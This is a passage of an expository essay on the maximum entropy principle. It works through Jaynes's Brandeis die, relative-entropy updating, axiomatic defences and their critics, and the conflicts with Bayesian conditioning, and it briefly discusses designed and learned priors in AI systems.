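# Known failures of the maximum entropy principle and their lessons for AI priors

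## What the maximum entropy principle says

The maximum entropy principle (MaxEnt) is a rule for assigning probabilities when the available information doesn't determine them. Someone who follows it chooses, from the probability distributions that fit what they know, the one with the greatest entropy, which is roughly the one that spreads probability most evenly. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed it in 1957 in work on statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of gases and other bulk matter from the motion of their molecules. Statisticians, economists and language-processing engineers have since adopted it, and some philosophers defend it as a general rule of rational belief. Critics argue that it gives wrong answers, sometimes in problems with only three or four possibilities.

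### Degrees of belief and how evidence changes them

Most parties to the dispute treat a probability as a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident someone is in a claim. A forecaster who thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not has a degree of belief of 0.5 that it will rain. A *prior* is the probability distribution a person holds before seeing some evidence, and a *posterior* is the one they hold afterwards. If someone is about to look at a fair die under a cup, their prior probability of a six is 1/6, and their posterior after looking is 0 or 1.

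Evidence usually doesn't reveal the exact outcome. When a person learns only that some event E has happened, *conditioning*, which philosophers also call conditionalization, tells them to replace P(A) with P(A given E), which is P(A and E) divided by P(E). Someone who hears that the die shows an even number raises their probability for a six from 1/6 to 1/3.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Caticha and Giffin (2006) distinguish Bayes' theorem from Bayes' rule. The theorem follows from the product rule of probability and relates the probabilities a person holds at a single time. The rule is an instruction to adopt the conditional probability as one's new belief, and a person can dispute it while accepting the theorem.

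The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that leaves E itself uncertain. If an experience shifts a person's probability for E to α, Jeffrey's rule gives

P_new(A) = α · P(A given E) + (1 − α) · P(A given not-E).

If someone glimpses the die across a dim room and becomes 80% sure it shows an even number, their probability for a six becomes 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27. The rule extends to any partition, which is a division of all the possibilities into cells that don't overlap. The person gives each cell its new probability and keeps the old proportions inside it. Conditioning is the special case in which one cell gets probability 1.

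### Entropy and the Brandeis die

To compare how much different distributions leave open, Jaynes borrowed a quantity that Claude Shannon had introduced for the theory of communication. The Shannon entropy of a distribution p over outcomes x is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where an outcome of probability zero adds nothing. The term −log p(x) is larger the more surprising x would be, so entropy is average surprise. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

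*Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (Jaynes, 1957) described the maximum entropy distribution as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (Williamson, 2024) describes it in nearly the same way, as non-committal about whatever the evidence does not settle.

The evidence must enter the calculation as constraints on the distribution, such as a fixed expected value or a fixed conditional probability. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, asked that the information be "testable", meaning that there is a procedure to determine whether any proposed distribution agrees with it. "There is at least a 90-percent probability that θ is above 10" is testable, but a report that Jones was very pleased at the idea of θ exceeding 100 is not.

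The standard illustration comes from Jaynes's 1962 lectures at Brandeis University. If all we know about a six-sided die is that its probabilities sum to 1, the uniform distribution, which assigns 1/6 to each face, has the greatest entropy. This agrees with the older principle of indifference. If we also know that the expected number of spots is 4.5, rather than the fair die's 3.5, infinitely many distributions fit, and MaxEnt selects the one with the greatest entropy.

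The method of Lagrange multipliers finds it. Give each constraint a multiplier, α for the sum of the probabilities and λ for the expected value, and look for the point at which the following expression is stationary:

−Σ p(x) log p(x) + α(Σ p(x) − 1) + λ(Σ x p(x) − 4.5).

Using natural logarithms, and setting the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero, one gets

−log p(x) − 1 + α + λx = 0.

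So log p(x) is a constant plus λx, and p(x) itself is a constant times e^(λx). The probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes the constant:

p(x) = e^(λx) / Z, where Z = e^λ + e^(2λ) + … + e^(6λ).

Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so this stationary point is the only maximum. The remaining step is to choose λ so that the expected value is 4.5. There is no simple formula for λ, but a computer can find it quickly. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* gives λ = 0.371, so each extra spot multiplies the probability by e^0.371, about 1.45. Setting λ to zero gives the uniform distribution, while an expected value of 2.5 would reverse the probabilities, favouring the low faces.

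Here is the answer beside the uniform distribution and two rivals that satisfy the same constraint.

| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Expected value | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | .167 | 3.5 | 2.58 |
| MaxEnt at 4.5 | .054 | .079 | .114 | .165 | .240 | .347 | 4.5 | 2.33 |
| Half on six | .100 | .100 | .100 | .100 | .100 | .500 | 4.5 | 2.16 |
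| Equal on three to six | 0 | 0 | .250 | .250 | .250 | .250 | 4.5 | 2.00 |

The last row shows what Jaynes had in mind. It rules out a one and a two, though nothing in the constraint gives a reason to. But the constraint doesn't require the probabilities to rise by the same factor at every step either, as they do in the MaxEnt row. That pattern comes from choosing to maximise entropy, and anyone who accepts the MaxEnt row needs a reason for that choice.

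The solution has the same exponential form whenever the constraints fix the expected values of functions f₁, f₂ and so on. Jaynes gives it as the exponential of λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …, divided by a normalising sum, with one multiplier λᵢ for each constraint. In physics, for example, a constraint on average energy yields the standard distribution for a gas at a given temperature.

### Relative entropy

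Entropy has no place for what a person believed beforehand. Relative entropy, also known as KL divergence, does. For a distribution p and a starting distribution q it is

D(p, q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ).

Relative entropy D(p, q) is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. It measures how far p has moved from q, though it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping p and q generally changes its value. *Relative-entropy updating* means moving from a prior q to the distribution that satisfies a new constraint with the smallest relative entropy from q. When q is uniform over n outcomes, D(p, q) equals log n − H(p), so minimizing relative entropy is the same as maximizing entropy. Someone who starts with a uniform prior and updates on an expected value of 4.5 therefore reaches the Brandeis answer, which has a relative entropy of 0.26 bits from that prior. With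 any other prior, the solution p(x) is proportional to q(x)e^(λx), the prior multiplied by an exponential factor.

Grünwald and Halpern, in their own *Updating Probabilities*, set out conditioning, Jeffrey's rule and relative-entropy updating as a ladder in which each rule generalises the one before. The proof is short. Suppose the constraint gives the cells U₁, U₂, … of a partition the new probabilities α₁, α₂, …. Any candidate p assigns a world w in cell Uⱼ the probability αⱼ · p(w given Uⱼ), and the prior assigns it q(Uⱼ) · q(w given Uⱼ). The logarithm of the ratio splits in two, and so does the relative entropy:

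D(p, q) = Σ αⱼ log( αⱼ / q(Uⱼ) ) + Σ αⱼ D( p given Uⱼ, q given Uⱼ ).

The constraint fixes the left-hand sum. The right-hand sum is never negative, and it is zero only when the probabilities within each cell of positive weight keep their old proportions, which is Jeffrey's rule. If one cell E has α = 1, the result is conditioning on E, and the relative entropy is log(1/q(E)). For the die, the relative entropy is 1 bit for the news that the number is even and 0.28 bits for the glimpse that makes an even number 80% likely.

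Caticha and Giffin, who defend relative-entropy updating, infer from this agreement that the method is completely compatible with Bayes' rule, and credit the result about Bayes' rule to earlier work by P. M. Williams. Wagner (2013), in *Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization*, accepts the algebra but calls the match with Jeffrey's rule "simply a fluke". Wagner extends Jeffrey's rule to evidence that sets only lower bounds on the new probabilities, and finds that the extended rule need not minimise relative entropy. The two procedures also differ in their justification. A person has grounds for using Jeffrey's rule when they judge that the evidence did not change the relative probabilities within each cell, but minimising relative entropy gives the same numbers without that judgement.

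### Choosing a prior and revising one

MaxEnt supplies a first distribution when someone has constraints but no prior, while relative-entropy updating is a rule for changing a prior they already have. The two share their mathematics, and both sides of the dispute have often treated them as one proposal. Hunter (2013), in *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference*, similarly distinguishes static theories, about which beliefs are consistent at one time, from dynamic ones, about how beliefs should change.

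In 1968 Jaynes used the principle to set a prior. In his example, an impurity atom sits at one of many sites in a crystal, and earlier X-ray experiments fix the average of cos(kx), a periodic function of its position x, at 0.3. MaxEnt then assigns each site a probability proportional to e^(0.63 cos(kx)). If an experimenter later fires neutrons at the crystal and counts how many bounce back, those counts enter through Bayes' theorem, with the MaxEnt distribution as the prior, and entropy is not used again. *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments* (Giffin and Caticha, 2007) describes the original method as restricted to a uniform starting point, and relative entropy as its extension to arbitrary priors, able to handle data and constraints together.

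The die shows how much the results of the two jobs can differ. Suppose someone's considered prior is the "half on six" row of the table, perhaps because they have seen dice from the same crooked supplier. They now learn that the expected value is 4.5. Their prior already satisfies this constraint, so relative-entropy updating leaves it unchanged and a six keeps its probability of 0.5. Someone who discards that background and applies MaxEnt afresh gets 0.347, and the arithmetic is correct in both cases.

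An observed average can also be confused with a constraint on the expected value. In Predictive Science Lab's version of the Brandeis problem, a die was tossed N times and the average was 4.5. This is an event, so one can condition on it. The statement "the expected value is 4.5" describes a probability distribution, not an event in the space of outcomes. Jaynes insisted on this difference in 1979, in a passage that Foley and Scharfenaker (2024) quote at length in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*. Going from the average to the expected value requires an extra step, which Uffink (1996) calls a constraint rule in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*. Uffink finds Jaynes's argument for the usual rule unsatisfactory and points out that MaxEnt gives very different probabilities under other rules.

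Suppose someone is certain that the die is fair and learns that two tosses averaged 4.5, for a total of 9. The possible pairs are 3 and 6, 4 and 5, 5 and 4, and 6 and 3, all equally likely. Conditioning gives the first toss the distribution in the last row of the table, with no chance of a one or a two, and leaves the next toss at 1/6 for every face. As the number of tosses grows, the distribution for any one of the *past* tosses approaches the MaxEnt row, while the next toss stays uniform. This convergence is an instance of a general result that Grünwald and Halpern cite as the reason entropy methods often work in practice. If the person is unsure whether the die is fair, the answer depends on their prior over possible biases, which the problem doesn't specify.

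Specialists also disagree about whether Bayes' rule or MaxEnt is more basic. Caticha and Giffin derive Bayes' rule from relative entropy, while Foley and Scharfenaker derive MaxEnt from Bayesian inference with a prior that favours high-entropy hypotheses. An objection to revising beliefs by relative entropy doesn't apply to someone who uses entropy only to choose an initial prior, as Jaynes did in 1968.

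### The alleged failures, and priors in AI systems

Critics say the entropy methods fail in four ways. First, the answers depend on the language of the problem, meaning the list of basic possibilities or predicates. A ball described as "red or not red" gets a probability of 1/2 of being red, while one described as "red, blue or green" gets 1/3. Second, for continuous quantities the answers depend on the parametrization, or choice of coordinates, so ignorance about the side of a cube and ignorance about its volume lead to different distributions. Jaynes conceded this weakness in 1968 and tried to repair it with a further principle. Third, in the Judy Benjamin problem, a lost soldier learns only what the odds are between two areas *if* she is in Red territory, and relative-entropy updating makes her more confident that she is in Blue. Fourth, the methods conflict with conditioning. Grünwald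 and Halpern report a theorem of Teddy Seidenfeld's that, for conditional information like the soldier's, no enlarged space of possibilities exists in which conditioning would give the same answer.

An AI system also needs some starting preference among the answers that fit its data, because a finite set of examples never singles one out. The system's makers specify a *designed prior*, such as a distribution that gives shorter programs more probability. A *learned prior* is the system's tendency to favour some functions or answers over others as a result of its architecture, data and training. Nobody writes this prior down, so researchers have to estimate it from the system's behaviour. The most familiar example is a base model, a language model before fine-tuning, which assigns a probability to every possible text. Developers can treat that distribution as the starting point for later training.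 Objections about choosing a first prior apply most directly to designed priors, whereas fine-tuning with a penalty on relative entropy from the base model is closer to revising an existing prior.

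## The case for maximum entropy as the rule of rational belief

### Assuming nothing beyond the evidence

Jaynes held that a person who adopts any distribution other than the MaxEnt one is claiming knowledge they don't have. In a passage from 1957 that Williamson quotes, Jaynes called this an "arbitrary assumption of information which by hypothesis we do not have". The Brandeis die, with its expected value of 4.5, lets us put a number on the charge. Write p* for the MaxEnt distribution. Since p*(x) = e^(λx)/Z, its logarithm is λx − log Z. Under any distribution p that satisfies the constraint, the average of this logarithm is 4.5λ − log Z, which is −H(p*). Putting that into the definition of relative entropy gives

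D(p, p*) = H(p*) − H(p).

A rival's shortfall in entropy is therefore exactly its relative entropy from the MaxEnt answer. "Half on six" falls short by 0.17 bits and "equal on three to six" by 0.33 bits. On Jaynes's view, these shortfalls measure information the person has made up.

This reasoning assumes that entropy is the right measure of how strong the assumptions in a distribution are, but a high-entropy distribution can still imply very confident beliefs. Brewer (2026), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, considers 100 unknown quantities, each with a uniform prior between 0 and 100. By the central limit theorem, their average has a roughly normal distribution centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 2.89. Someone who claims ignorance about each quantity is therefore about 95% sure that the average lies between 44 and 56.

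Brewer's remedy is a hierarchical model in which the expected value is unknown and has its own prior. Brewer proves that the resulting distribution still maximises entropy relative to the original prior, but under a constraint on the whole distribution of the average. A defender of MaxEnt can reply that doubt about the average was always part of the evidence and that the first calculation left it out. But a constraint of this kind can determine almost all of the result, and any distribution is the MaxEnt answer to some problem if the constraints are restrictive enough.

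Defenders have therefore looked for arguments that don't assume that entropy measures information. Jaynes based one on counting, and Shore and Johnson based another on consistency.

### Jaynes's concentration theorem

*Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) compares some of the ways five dice can total 19. The faces 6, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can come up in 120 orders, but four 4s and a 3 can come up in only 5. If all ordered sequences are equally likely, the first result is 24 times as probable as the second.

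With more rolls the imbalance becomes enormous. The number of sequences of N rolls in which face i appears nᵢ times is

W = N! / (n₁! n₂! … n₆!).

Stirling's approximation for factorials gives log W ≈ N · H(f), where f is the list of frequencies nᵢ/N and the logarithms are natural, so that entropy is in nats. If one set of frequencies has slightly higher entropy than another, the ratio of their sequence counts therefore grows exponentially with N. For 1,000 rolls that average 4.5, the MaxEnt frequencies have an entropy of 1.614 nats, and the "half on six" frequencies have 1.498. The difference, multiplied by 1,000, is about 116, so there are roughly e^116, or 10^50, sequences with the MaxEnt frequencies for every one with the "half on six" frequencies.

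How tightly the sequences cluster is the subject of *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (Jaynes, 1979). The shortfall in entropy, H(p*) − H(f), is the relative entropy D(f, p*), and for frequencies close to p* this is approximately

½ Σ (fᵢ − p*ᵢ)² / p*ᵢ.

The gap between a sequence's entropy and the maximum, multiplied by twice the number of rolls, becomes the chi-squared statistic, which statisticians use to compare observed counts with expected ones. The frequencies of the six faces have four degrees of freedom, because they must sum to 1 and the rolls must average 4.5. A chi-squared variable with four degrees of freedom is below 9.49 in 95% of cases. For 1,000 rolls, that limit corresponds to an entropy gap of 9.49 divided by 2,000, or 0.0047 nats. So about 95% of the sequences of 1,000 rolls that average 4.5 have an entropy between 1.609 and 1.614 nats. In a similar share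 of them, sixes make up between 33% and 37% of the rolls. With 10,000 rolls, the entropy margin shrinks to 0.0005 nats.

Jaynes concluded that someone who knows only the average should expect frequencies like those in the overwhelming majority of long sequences with that average, and should set their probabilities to match. But counting sequences equally doesn't by itself justify a belief about the next roll. Giving all possible sequences equal weight is already a probability judgement, because it assumes that the rolls are independent and the die is fair. Someone certain of this learns only about past rolls from the average, as in the earlier example of two tosses.

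Another possible weighting comes from a uniform prior over all the possible biases of the die. Every list of counts is then equally likely, so in the five-dice example the odds of 24 to 1 become even. Someone with this prior who learns only that a very long run averaged 4.5 would give a six on the next roll a probability of about 0.342 and a five about 0.261, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 under MaxEnt. The two answers are close in this case, but a different prior over biases would change the first answer.

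Later versions of the theorem make its dependence on a prior explicit. *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (Grünwald, 2008) characterises how close an arbitrary starting distribution Q, once conditioned on a constraint, comes to the distribution that minimises relative entropy from Q subject to that constraint. MaxEnt is the special case where Q is uniform, so the choice of a uniform Q needs a separate justification.

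### The Shore–Johnson axioms

The computer scientists John Shore and Rodney Johnson (1980) asked how any reasonable method of inference should behave, rather than what entropy measures. They required that a method give consistent results when there is more than one way to take the same information into account, and expressed this requirement as four axioms. The table pairs each axiom with its part in the proof, following the reconstruction by the physicists Jizba and Korbel (2018) in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*.

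| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | The same information leads to a single answer | Excludes rules that leave several distributions tied |
| Invariance | Relabelling the outcomes, or changing coordinates, only relabels the answer | Makes the rule treat all outcomes alike |
| Subset independence | Information about one group of outcomes doesn't alter the relative probabilities inside another group | With the two axioms above, makes the quantity to maximise a sum, Σ g(p(x)) |
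| System independence | Information about two separate systems gives the same result whether one handles them apart or together | Narrows down the function g |

For the die, subset independence means that information about the odds of a two against a four should not change the odds of a one against a three. Jizba and Korbel list a fifth requirement, that someone with no information should assign the uniform distribution. *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) points out that Shore and Johnson had included this requirement only implicitly.

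The logarithm enters with system independence. Let one system have outcomes i and another have outcomes j, with a separate expected-value constraint on each. Maximising Σ g(pᵢⱼ) with Lagrange multipliers gives

g′(pᵢⱼ) = constant + (a term for i) + (a term for j).

Shore and Johnson assumed that the joint answer must be the product of the two separate answers, pᵢⱼ = uᵢvⱼ. Then g′(uv) must be the sum of a function of u and a function of v. The only smooth functions with this property are logarithms, up to rescaling and an added constant. So g(p) is −p log p, up to terms that make no difference, and the quantity to maximise is Shannon's entropy. The same approach with a non-uniform prior leads to relative entropy. Shore and Johnson concluded that the two methods are "uniquely correct" for information in the form of expected values.

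The logicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská reached a similar result in 1990 from principles of common sense. *Common sense and maximum entropy* (Paris, 1998) states that MaxEnt is the only inference process that obeys those principles, and argues that within this narrow setting a single principle is enough. Landes, Rafiee Rad and Williamson (2022) note in *Determining Maximal Entropy Functions for Objective Bayesian Inductive Logic* that axiomatic treatments of MaxEnt bring out properties such as the irrelevance of extraneous information and independence in the absence of evidence of dependence. Shore and Johnson's proof also relies on this default independence, though their axiom doesn't state it.

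### Uffink's objection

The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink challenged the uniqueness claim in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (Uffink, 1995). The step he disputed is the one that makes the joint answer a product. On a weaker reading of system independence, which Korbel regards as the original one, the joint answer has only to agree with the separate answers about each system taken alone. It may still contain a correlation between them. The axioms then allow a person to maximise any member of the family

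U_q(p) = (Σ p(x)^q)^(1/(1−q)), for any q above zero.

As q approaches 1, this becomes the exponential of Shannon's entropy and picks out the same distribution. Other values of q give different rules.

The disagreement appears with just two events. Suppose someone knows only that A and B each have a probability of 0.7. For q = 2, maximising U_q means minimising the sum of the squared probabilities.

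| Rule | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | P(B given A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon (q = 1) | .49 | .21 | .21 | .09 | .70 |
| q = 2 | .45 | .25 | .25 | .05 | .64 |

Both rows match the two known probabilities. But under the q = 2 rule, learning that A has happened makes B less likely, although nothing in the evidence links them. Steve Pressé and colleagues had this sort of result in mind when they argued, in a debate Korbel summarises, that the other entropies introduce biases the data don't warrant.

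Jizba and Korbel answer that having no information about an interaction is different from having information that there is none. They also give a case in which Shannon's entropy produces an unwarranted correlation between two qubits, the elementary units of quantum information. Qubits can be entangled, meaning that describing each one separately doesn't capture the state of the pair. Suppose an experimenter knows only the average result, b, of a particular joint measurement. When b is between about 0.41 and 0.5, an unentangled state fits the data, but maximizing Shannon's entropy selects an entangled one. Rules with q of 2 or more don't produce this unwarranted entanglement.

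Jizba and Korbel's other example comes from proton collisions, where a rule with q between 1.05 and 1.10 fits the momentum of the particles produced better than Shannon's does. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2025), a guide for practitioners, also recommends the wider family for strongly correlated systems in economics and ecology. These applications help someone who already expects correlations, but they give no one else a reason to choose q = 1.1, and without that expectation it may well be sensible to assume independence by default. Still, Shore and Johnson claimed that consistency alone leads to Shannon's entropy, and Jizba and Korbel show that the proof needs a further axiom, *strong system independence*, which lets us treat separate systems as probabilistically independent. Axioms about information itself don't restore uniqueness either once they are generalised. In *When Shannon and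 Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019), Jizba and Korbel connect that approach to the same family of entropies.

### Reformulation invariance

Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (June 2026) try to close the gap in another way in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*. They start by requiring that equivalent versions of a problem have the same answer. Their example is a building with several floors, each divided into rooms, and the task is to infer how many people are in each room.

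If the information concerns only the floor totals, the inferred totals should be the same as if nobody had mentioned rooms. A fact about the first floor shouldn't change the inference about the others when nothing connects them. And when there is no information about rooms, the inferred share of a floor's occupants in each room shouldn't depend on how many occupants the floor has. Trésor and colleagues prove that, given some technical conditions, a method meets these requirements exactly when it minimises an f-divergence from some starting distribution q. An f-divergence has the form Σ p(x) f(q(x)/p(x)), where f is a strictly convex function. Relative entropy is the case f = −log. If the results also must not depend on the rooms' names, q has to be uniform.

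When you learn that an event has happened, minimizing any f-divergence gives the same result as conditioning on that event. Caticha and Giffin's point that relative entropy reproduces Bayes' rule is therefore no reason to prefer it to other f-divergences.

Two more requirements narrow the field to relative entropy. The first extends the separation of room ratios from floor totals to cases with information about both, which leaves a smaller family, the α-divergences, corresponding to Uffink's entropies. The second extends the separation to weighted totals. If each occupant of a room pays a certain rent, learning a floor's total rent shouldn't affect the inferred ratios between its rooms. Trésor and colleagues note that no Shore–Johnson axiom addresses this kind of reweighting, and they believe their addition settles the question Uffink raised. Their proof also covers continuous quantities,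 whereas earlier axiomatic results applied only to finite sets of possibilities.

The theorem identifies a sufficient assumption, but it is doubtful that this assumption is just another case of putting the same problem differently. Trésor and colleagues themselves describe each narrowing as an additional independence requirement. MaxEnt also violates the condition about rent if that condition is taken literally. In the Brandeis problem, raising the expected value from 3.5 to 4.5 changes the ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring faces from 1 to 1.45. The formal axiom is looser because it lets the starting distribution vary with the weights. Someone who prefers another value of q can reject it, just as Uffink rejected the product rule.

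### Williamson's three norms

Jon Williamson defends MaxEnt as part of *objective Bayesianism*, the view that a person's evidence largely determines what their degrees of belief should be. Williamson sets out three norms:

- **Structural:** degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Confidence that the next card is black equals confidence that it is a spade plus confidence that it is a club.
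- **Evidential:** degrees of belief fit the evidence, and in particular match any known empirical probabilities. Someone who has established that the pack is complete believes to degree 0.25 that the next card is a club.
- **Equivocation:** degrees of belief otherwise spread as evenly as possible over the basic possibilities, which Williamson takes to be those the person's language can express. If an experiment has four outcomes and the first has an empirical probability of 0.1, each of the others gets 0.3.

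The third norm uses entropy to measure how evenly beliefs are spread. Williamson supports the norms with arguments about avoidable losses in betting. His version differs from Jaynes's because Jaynes rejected empirical probabilities in the world. It also handles some awkward evidence differently. Suppose we know that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75. The two distributions have equal entropy, so maximising entropy alone can't choose between them. Williamson's Evidential norm permits any degree of belief between the two values, and equivocation then selects 0.5.

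On this view, a person who gets new evidence recomputes the distribution from all the evidence they now have, rather than revising their earlier probabilities. Suppose someone learns that the expected value of a die roll is 4.5, and later that the probability of a six is 1/6. If they apply Jeffrey's rule to the MaxEnt distribution based on the first fact, the probability of a five rises from 0.240 to 0.306, but the expected value drops to 4.08, which contradicts what they learned first. If they recompute with both facts as constraints, the probability of a five is 0.442 and the expected value stays at 4.5. Relative-entropy updating would give the same result if they reimposed the old constraint at the second step. Recomputing also lets a person drop evidence that proves mistaken, whereas conditioning can never raise a probability from zero.

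### Extending the principle to richer languages

MaxEnt is straightforward when there are finitely many possibilities. But many scientific claims contain "every" or "some" and range over an unlimited number of objects. A language that can express such claims has infinitely many possible states, and there is no uniform distribution over them.

Williamson's solution, developed with Jürgen Landes and others, is to compare distributions on larger and larger finite parts of the language. Let Hₙ(P) be the entropy of P over all descriptions of the first n objects. P has greater entropy than Q if Hₙ(P) exceeds Hₙ(Q) for every n from some point on. A person should then use the distributions that fit the evidence and for which no other fitting distribution has greater entropy. Williamson calls this the principle of *maximal* entropy, since there may be several such distributions or none.

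For example, suppose the only evidence is that "everything is U" has a probability of 0.7. The first n objects have 2ⁿ possible descriptions in terms of U, including one in which all n are U. Maximum entropy assigns 0.7 to that description and spreads the remaining 0.3 evenly over the others. As n grows, the share of that 0.3 in which the first object is U approaches half, so the probability that it is U approaches 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85.

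Landes and colleagues show that the method often reduces to conditioning a uniform distribution on the evidence. This uniform distribution gives equal probability to all descriptions of the first n objects, for every n. The reduction holds if the evidence consists of sentences that a person accepts outright and the uniform distribution assigns those sentences a positive probability. If the evidence is a single sentence whose truth is uncertain, the method agrees with Jeffrey's rule. In some cases where the uniform distribution gives the evidence a probability of zero, no maximal distribution exists. Williamson's convention is then to draw only those conclusions that hold in every distribution that fits the evidence.

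Even when the maximum entropy method gives an answer, the answer can be surprising. Landes and colleagues consider the premise "either the first object is U, or some object bears the relation V to every object". The uniform distribution gives the second alternative a probability of zero, because V would have to hold in infinitely many independent cases. The maximum entropy answer therefore makes it certain that the first object is U, even though the premise leaves open which alternative is true and the rule's appeal is that it doesn't go beyond the evidence.

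Learning from experience is difficult for the same reason. Under the uniform distribution, facts about different objects are independent, so someone who conditions on seeing 100 objects, all of them U, still gives the next object a probability of 1/2 of being U. Rolls are likewise independent under the uniform weighting of dice sequences. To predict that the next object is U, the person must first use the Evidential norm to turn the observations into a constraint, such as an empirical probability close to 1, and maximising entropy doesn't determine how to do that.

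## The case for conditioning alone

MaxEnt can't use a run of observations until someone converts them into a constraint. Abner Shimony, a physicist and philosopher, and Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, are the best-known defenders of the view that this conversion should be unnecessary. They hold that evidence is an event a person learns, and that the right response is to condition on it. In their view, a person who receives information that looks like a constraint, such as "the expected value of this die is 4.5", must first turn it into an event with its own prior probability.

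### Turning a constraint into an event

The claim that a die's expected value is 4.5 doesn't correspond to any set of faces, so conditioning on it requires a larger space of possibilities. Foley and Scharfenaker illustrate such a space with an urn of unknown composition. Each possible composition is a hypothesis that determines how likely any particular sample is. "The tickets in this urn average 4.5" is an event in this space because it is true of some compositions and false of others. Similarly, each possible bias of a die is a hypothesis, and only some biases give an expected value of 4.5.

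The calculation is short for a three-sided die numbered 1 to 3. Suppose a person has a uniform prior over all possible biases (p₁, p₂, p₃), which gives each face a probability of 1/3 on the next roll. They then learn that the expected value of a roll is m. The biases that fit satisfy p₃ − p₁ = m − 2, so p₂ can be anything from 0 to 1 − |m − 2|. Because the prior was uniform, these values remain equally likely, and the probability of rolling a 2 is their midpoint, (1 − |m − 2|)/2. Here is that answer beside the MaxEnt one.

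| Expected value | Probability of a 2, MaxEnt | Probability of a 2, conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 or 2.5 | .268 | .250 |
| 1.8 or 2.2 | .323 | .400 |
| 2 | .333 | .500 |

In the right-hand column, the probability of a 2 rises above 1/3 if the expected value is within 1/3 of 2 and falls below 1/3 if it is further away. In the MaxEnt column it never rises, and most of the case against MaxEnt as a rule for learning rests on that. But a different prior over biases would have produced a different right-hand column, and conditioning doesn't determine which prior to start with.

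### Averages in a sample

In practice, people observe averages and are seldom told expected values. The usual constraint rule sets the expected value equal to the observed average. Uffink argues that whether MaxEnt and conditioning conflict depends crucially on the choice of rule.

The usual rule does worst with small samples. Suppose somebody rolls the three-sided die once and gets a 3. The observed average is 3, and the only distribution with an expected value of 3 makes another 3 certain. Conditioning a uniform prior over biases on the same roll gives another 3 a probability of 1/2.

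*On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle* (2009) compares the two approaches on fifteen such problems, and distinguishes questions about the "old" throws that produced the average from questions about a "new" throw of the same die. If there was only one old throw and the average was 3, that throw was certainly a 3, but the next one may not be. *Maximum entropy method* (2015) explains the mistake similarly. A sample average is exactly the expected value of a random draw *from the sample*, so using it as a constraint changes the question, and MaxEnt gives the correct answer to the changed question.

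Defenders of entropy methods can accept all this. In *Entropic Inference*, Caticha (2012) blames incorrect inferences from small samples on the constraint rule rather than entropy. Caticha also points out that one can calculate the average of the squares, the cubes or any other function of the results from the data, and entropy doesn't determine which averages should become constraints. (Using all of them would return the observed frequencies.) Caticha therefore holds that the method gives no answer when data are the only information.

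Caticha proposes a method for someone who knows that the expected value of some quantity is relevant but doesn't know what that value is. This person maximises entropy with the multiplier λ left open, which gives a family of distributions, then puts a prior on λ and estimates it from the data with Bayes' theorem. The person therefore learns from the data by conditioning, which is much of what defenders of conditioning want.

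### Seidenfeld's odd roll

Conditioning and MaxEnt can conflict even when nobody mistakes an average for an expected value. In Seidenfeld's example, someone knows only that the expected value of a six-sided die is 3.5, so MaxEnt gives every face 1/6. The die is then rolled out of sight, and they learn that it came up odd. Conditioning gives 1/3 each to 1, 3 and 5. MaxEnt, with "odd" added to the old constraint, gives them .216, .318 and .466. This makes a 5 more than twice as likely as a 1, although the person learned only that the roll wasn't even. The odd faces average 3, so the higher ones need more probability to keep the expected value at 3.5.

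Seidenfeld's condition for agreement between conditioning and MaxEnt is that the old constraint still holds after conditioning. Conditioning gives the odd faces probabilities proportional to e^(λx) for the old λ, while MaxEnt gives them probabilities proportional to e^(μx) for some new μ. These match only if λ = μ, so the conditioned distribution must have the old expected value. If the person had learned that the roll was a 1 or a 6, both methods would have given each of those faces probability 1/2, because 1 and 6 also average 3.5. The methods always agree if each earlier constraint is only that some event occurred, because an event with probability 1 keeps that probability after conditioning.

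Williamson recomputes beliefs from all the evidence and abandons conditioning when it violates a constraint that the evidence still supports. This is persuasive when someone learns two facts about a die's long-run behaviour, as in the earlier case where they knew the expected value and the probability of a six. But here the second fact is about a single roll. Someone who knows that this roll was odd has no reason to keep expecting 3.5 from it, whatever the die's long-run average.

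Williamson's approach can reproduce the answer from conditioning if we describe the evidence more carefully, treating 3.5 as the average roll implied by the die's physical chances. A die that shows 1 half the time and 6 the other half has this average, and any odd roll of it must be a 1. A die equally split between 3 and 4, or between 5 and 2, also has this average. The constraint therefore doesn't limit the relative chances of the three odd faces, and spreading belief evenly over them gives 1/3 each. So the example is strong evidence against mechanically carrying a constraint forward, but weaker evidence against MaxEnt itself.

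### The Friedman–Shimony theorem

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony described a more general conflict in their 1971 article *Jaynes's maximum entropy prescription and probability theory*. They asked what someone who uses MaxEnt must believe before learning an expected value, if learning it is an event like any other. The three-sided die is again the simplest case.

With no information about the die, MaxEnt gives each face 1/3. With an expected value of m, it gives face x the probability e^(λx)/Z, so that

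p₁ · p₃ = e^(4λ)/Z² = p₂².

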